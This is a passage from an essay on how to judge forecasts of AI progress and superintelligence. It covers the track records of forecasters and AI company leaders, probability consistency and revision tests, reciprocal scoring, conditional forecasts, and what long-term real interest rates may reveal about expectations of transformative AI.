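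In mid-2026 the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was still December 2035, but that date depends partly on the question's wording. The question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so it could stay open long after everyone agrees that the problem is solved.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. When they predicted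 something would happen in six months, Todd thinks a forecast of six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

He blames part of his error on misreading test scores. When AI improves steadily, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so scores that look stuck near zero can start rising quickly. This correction is useful, but it applies to tests, which make up much of Todd's list. He and most other forecasters also correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now.

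### Forecasts that were too fast

The best-known forecast to have predicted faster progress than occurred is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable quantities moved at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025. By July 2026, with more data, they put the pace at about 75%. At that rate, AI would reach the scenario's end-of-2027 level around the end of 2028.

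AI 2027 predicted that AI would score 85% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model got 74.5%. The forecasters also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research in 2025, but OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than in the scenario. Measuring progress as a percentage of the predicted pace doesn't test whether a probability was accurate, and the people grading the scenario had helped write it. Even so, this detailed scenario, which most readers found outlandish, was off by a smaller factor than many cautious forecasts.

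Some company leaders did worse. In late 2024 Elon Musk expected AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, and in January 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, as Gizmodo reported. Musk was wrong, and although Amodei's forecast has a year left, the best models still fall short of freelancers on most of the Remote Labor Index.

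Participants in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, so the participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

### Why short-run skill may not carry over

Someone who badly underestimated AI progress between 2022 and 2025 should probably lose some credibility about 2115, but it's hard to say how much. The 2022 tournament was meant partly to find out, and its first results are discouraging. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and people's accuracy had practically no correlation with the risks they expected by 2100. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extends the current trend, though nobody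 would trust that rule to forecast 89 years ahead.

Near-term tests may also fail to separate people who disagree about the long term. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* graded forecasts by 421 people. Those who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. One reason is that two people can agree about next year's AI benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI cites Lifland and Erdil, who disagree about how well benchmarks measure progress toward human-level AI.

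A good forecasting record also may not last. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded two surveys in which AI researchers predicted the same milestones. The 2016 group looked very accurate: they were too early on six milestones and too late on six, and the truth fell outside their 90% range only once. In the 2022 survey, all nine of the milestones that AI had reached when he graded it came sooner than predicted, eight of them outside the 90% range. Some had already happened when the survey went out. Only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had taken part in 2016, so this isn't a test of individual skill, but it does show that one accurate survey of AI researchers is little reason to trust the next.

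Superforecasters, whose skill Tetlock's research made famous, earned their reputation on geopolitical questions that would soon have answers. Experts had chosen questions about events with a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Tetlock and colleagues argue that there are good statistical reasons to expect superforecasters' advantage to shrink toward zero as events get rarer, and that it may take centuries to find out who is well calibrated on rare events.

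The choice between the two groups matters less for a 2115 forecast than their scores suggest. In 2022, their median forecasts of AGI by 2100 were only about ten percentage points apart, so even a reader who ignored the superforecasters entirely wouldn't change their estimate much.

### Numbers that contradict each other

Some mistakes in a forecast are visible before the outcome is known. For example, superintelligence by 2115 must be at least as likely as superintelligence by 2100. People break even rules this obvious. In one forecasting experiment, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, dropped 72 of 1,479 participants for giving logically impossible answers to at least two questions. One such answer would be a 25% chance that a number is below 100 but a 5% chance that it's below 200.

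It can also be clear that a group is overconfident before the outcome is known. In late 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked his readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. On a question about how well AI would do in programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half of them could be right, whatever happened (Carlini 2025). The AI researchers whose forecasts for the automation of every occupation clustered near 0% and near 100% were also overconfident as a group, since one of the clusters must be badly wrong.

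Consistency is only a minimum standard. Someone who gives a 0% chance for every date passes all of these tests.

### Predictable revisions

A more demanding test is that forecasters shouldn't expect their forecasts to rise or fall on average. If someone says 80% today but expects to say 90% in 2030 whatever happens, they should say 90% now. They can still expect to revise a forecast, as long as the possible rises and falls balance once weighted by their probabilities. In the earlier example, a forecast of 80% for 2115 rises to 100% if superintelligence arrives by the end of 2028 (a 30% chance) and falls to about 71% if it doesn't. The average is 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 71.4% = 80%, the same as today's forecast.

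This makes tiny probabilities hard to justify. If there is a chance *c* that a person will one day give superintelligence at least a 1% chance of arriving by 2115, their probability today must be at least *c* × 1%. For someone who says one in a million, *c* can be at most one in 10,000. The commenter of 2015 should have been at least 99.99% sure that no news would ever persuade them to say 1%. It's hard to believe anyone could be that sure of their own future opinions, especially given how AI developed over the next eleven years.

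The test applies to probabilities for a fixed deadline, and it can mislead people who apply it to dates. Alexander found that between 2016 and 2022, the researchers' predicted dates slipped by a median of three years. He compares this with *Platt's law*, the joke that human-level AI is always 30 years away, and suspects that people name a comfortable distance instead of working out a date. He may be right, but a date can also slip without anyone making a mistake. Someone who thinks human-level AI has a constant 2% chance of arriving each year will put the even-odds date about 34 years away. If it hasn't arrived ten years later, they will correctly give the same distance again, which moves the date back by ten years.

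During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community all moved their dates for AGI later. Between January and April 2026, repeat forecasters who changed their dates moved them earlier. This record looks somewhat reassuring, because unpredictable revisions should sometimes reverse. It would be more suspicious if someone's revisions always went the same way. Two revisions in the same direction prove nothing, since that happens half the time by chance if each revision is equally likely to go either way. Under the same assumption, the chance that ten revisions all go the same way is one in 512.

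The expert panel's revisions look less sound. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 means the technology of the decade, 8 the technology of the century and 9 the technology of the millennium. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The same people answered both times, so a change of members didn't cause the rise. One rise is not evidence of a mistake. But the superforecasters had already underestimated AI in 2022, and a member who knew this could have guessed that the next revision would be upward.

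A forecaster can also change their mind too much. If they start at probability *p* and revise properly until the answer is known, the squares of all the changes add up to *p*(1 − *p*) on average. At 80% that is 0.16, equivalent to 16 changes of ten percentage points each. Someone who moves their 2115 forecast ten points after every major AI release would reach that total within a couple of years, with most of the century still to come. They are probably treating news about when superintelligence will arrive as news about whether it will.

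### Rewarding forecasters for agreeing

Nobody can pay today's forecasters in 2116 for being right, so Karger and colleagues propose a substitute called *reciprocal scoring*. The organizers split good forecasters into two teams that don't communicate, and reward each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast. If forecasters expect the other team to try hard to find the truth, their best strategy is to do the same.

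Researchers tested a version of this method in June 2021 with ten questions on topics such as the weather and oil prices at the end of the month. They told one group of participants that they would be scored against the real outcomes and a second group that they would be scored against a panel of superforecasters. They told a third group that accuracy didn't matter. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used people's full range of answers, the group scored against outcomes did slightly better than the group scored against the panel. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls the results very promising, but notes that comparing people with an expert panel isn't quite the same as having two teams predict each other. It is still unclear whether the method works as well elsewhere.

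Karger and colleagues list several ways the method could fail. Forecasters might be lazy, or cheat by talking to a friend on the other team. They might also leave out something they know if they think the other team doesn't know it. This last problem shrinks with large teams, because if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%.

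For superintelligence, shared mistakes are a bigger worry. In 2022 the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025. Under reciprocal scoring, a superforecaster who believed the chance was 30% but expected the others to say 2.3% would have scored better by saying 2.3% too. The method can make people work harder and report more carefully, but it can't be used to detect a mistake that all the forecasters share.

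### Questions that split the future

A forecaster can also link the distant question to a near one. Suppose someone gives superintelligence an 80% chance by 2115, and thinks there is a 40% chance that by the end of 2030 AI will beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. If they would raise their 2115 forecast to 90% if that happens, they must lower it to about 73% if it doesn't, because 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 73.3% = 80%. In 2031 anyone can score the 40% forecast and check whether the forecaster has moved to 90% or 73% as promised.

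This makes it harder to explain away bad news, but it doesn't test the 90% or the 73%. Only one of the two will ever be checked against an outcome, which may still be 85 years away.

Conditional forecasts are also easy to mistake for claims about causes. Karger and colleagues give the example of face masks in a pandemic. Someone who thinks masks save lives might still predict more deaths if the government requires them than if it doesn't, because governments are likelier to require masks when a pandemic is severe. Similarly, a person could think superintelligence is likelier by 2115 if governments agree on a pause than if they don't, without believing that pauses speed up AI. They might think governments will agree to a pause only if superintelligence looks close.

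### What interest rates can reveal

Investors have money at stake now, so their behavior might show what they expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the best place to look is long-term real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save for the future, and so do people who expect it to kill them. With less saving, borrowers have to pay more. In a simple textbook version,

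real interest rate ≈ ρ + γ*g* + δ

where ρ is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. Chow and colleagues count AI as transformative if it raises economic growth above 30% a year. If γ is 1, going from 2% growth to 30% would raise the interest rate by 28 percentage points, which would be hard to miss. Stock prices are a worse guide, because faster growth raises profits but higher interest rates make future profits worth less today.

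When Chow and colleagues first made the argument in 2023, 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or investors were badly underestimating it. Low rates are consistent with either explanation, and investors' record of predicting AI isn't obviously better than anyone else's.

More recent work has made the signal harder to interpret. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that long-term US government bond yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average around the release dates of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. In the paper's model, this means the releases made investors expect slower growth, or think both extinction and extreme abundance less likely. The model can't separate those two extremes, since money is useless after either. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025)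 replicated the fall but found that yields rose by about 0.1 percentage points around the release of models that anyone can download. With those releases included, the overall effect was hard to distinguish from zero.

Economists also disagree about which way interest rates should move. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) found that expecting transformative AI could raise rates well before it arrives. Maresca's newer paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), describes a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and the risk-free rate falls to near zero.

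Even in a perfectly efficient market, interest rates would not directly measure the probability of superintelligence by 2115. A 50-year rate from 2023 covers only the period up to 2073. Superintelligence could also exist by 2115 without changing any quantity in the formula, if it stayed in one laboratory and did not affect growth or survival. If long-term rates fell, it could be because investors had stopped expecting superintelligence, or because they expected it and that expectation lowered rates, as in Maresca's newer model.
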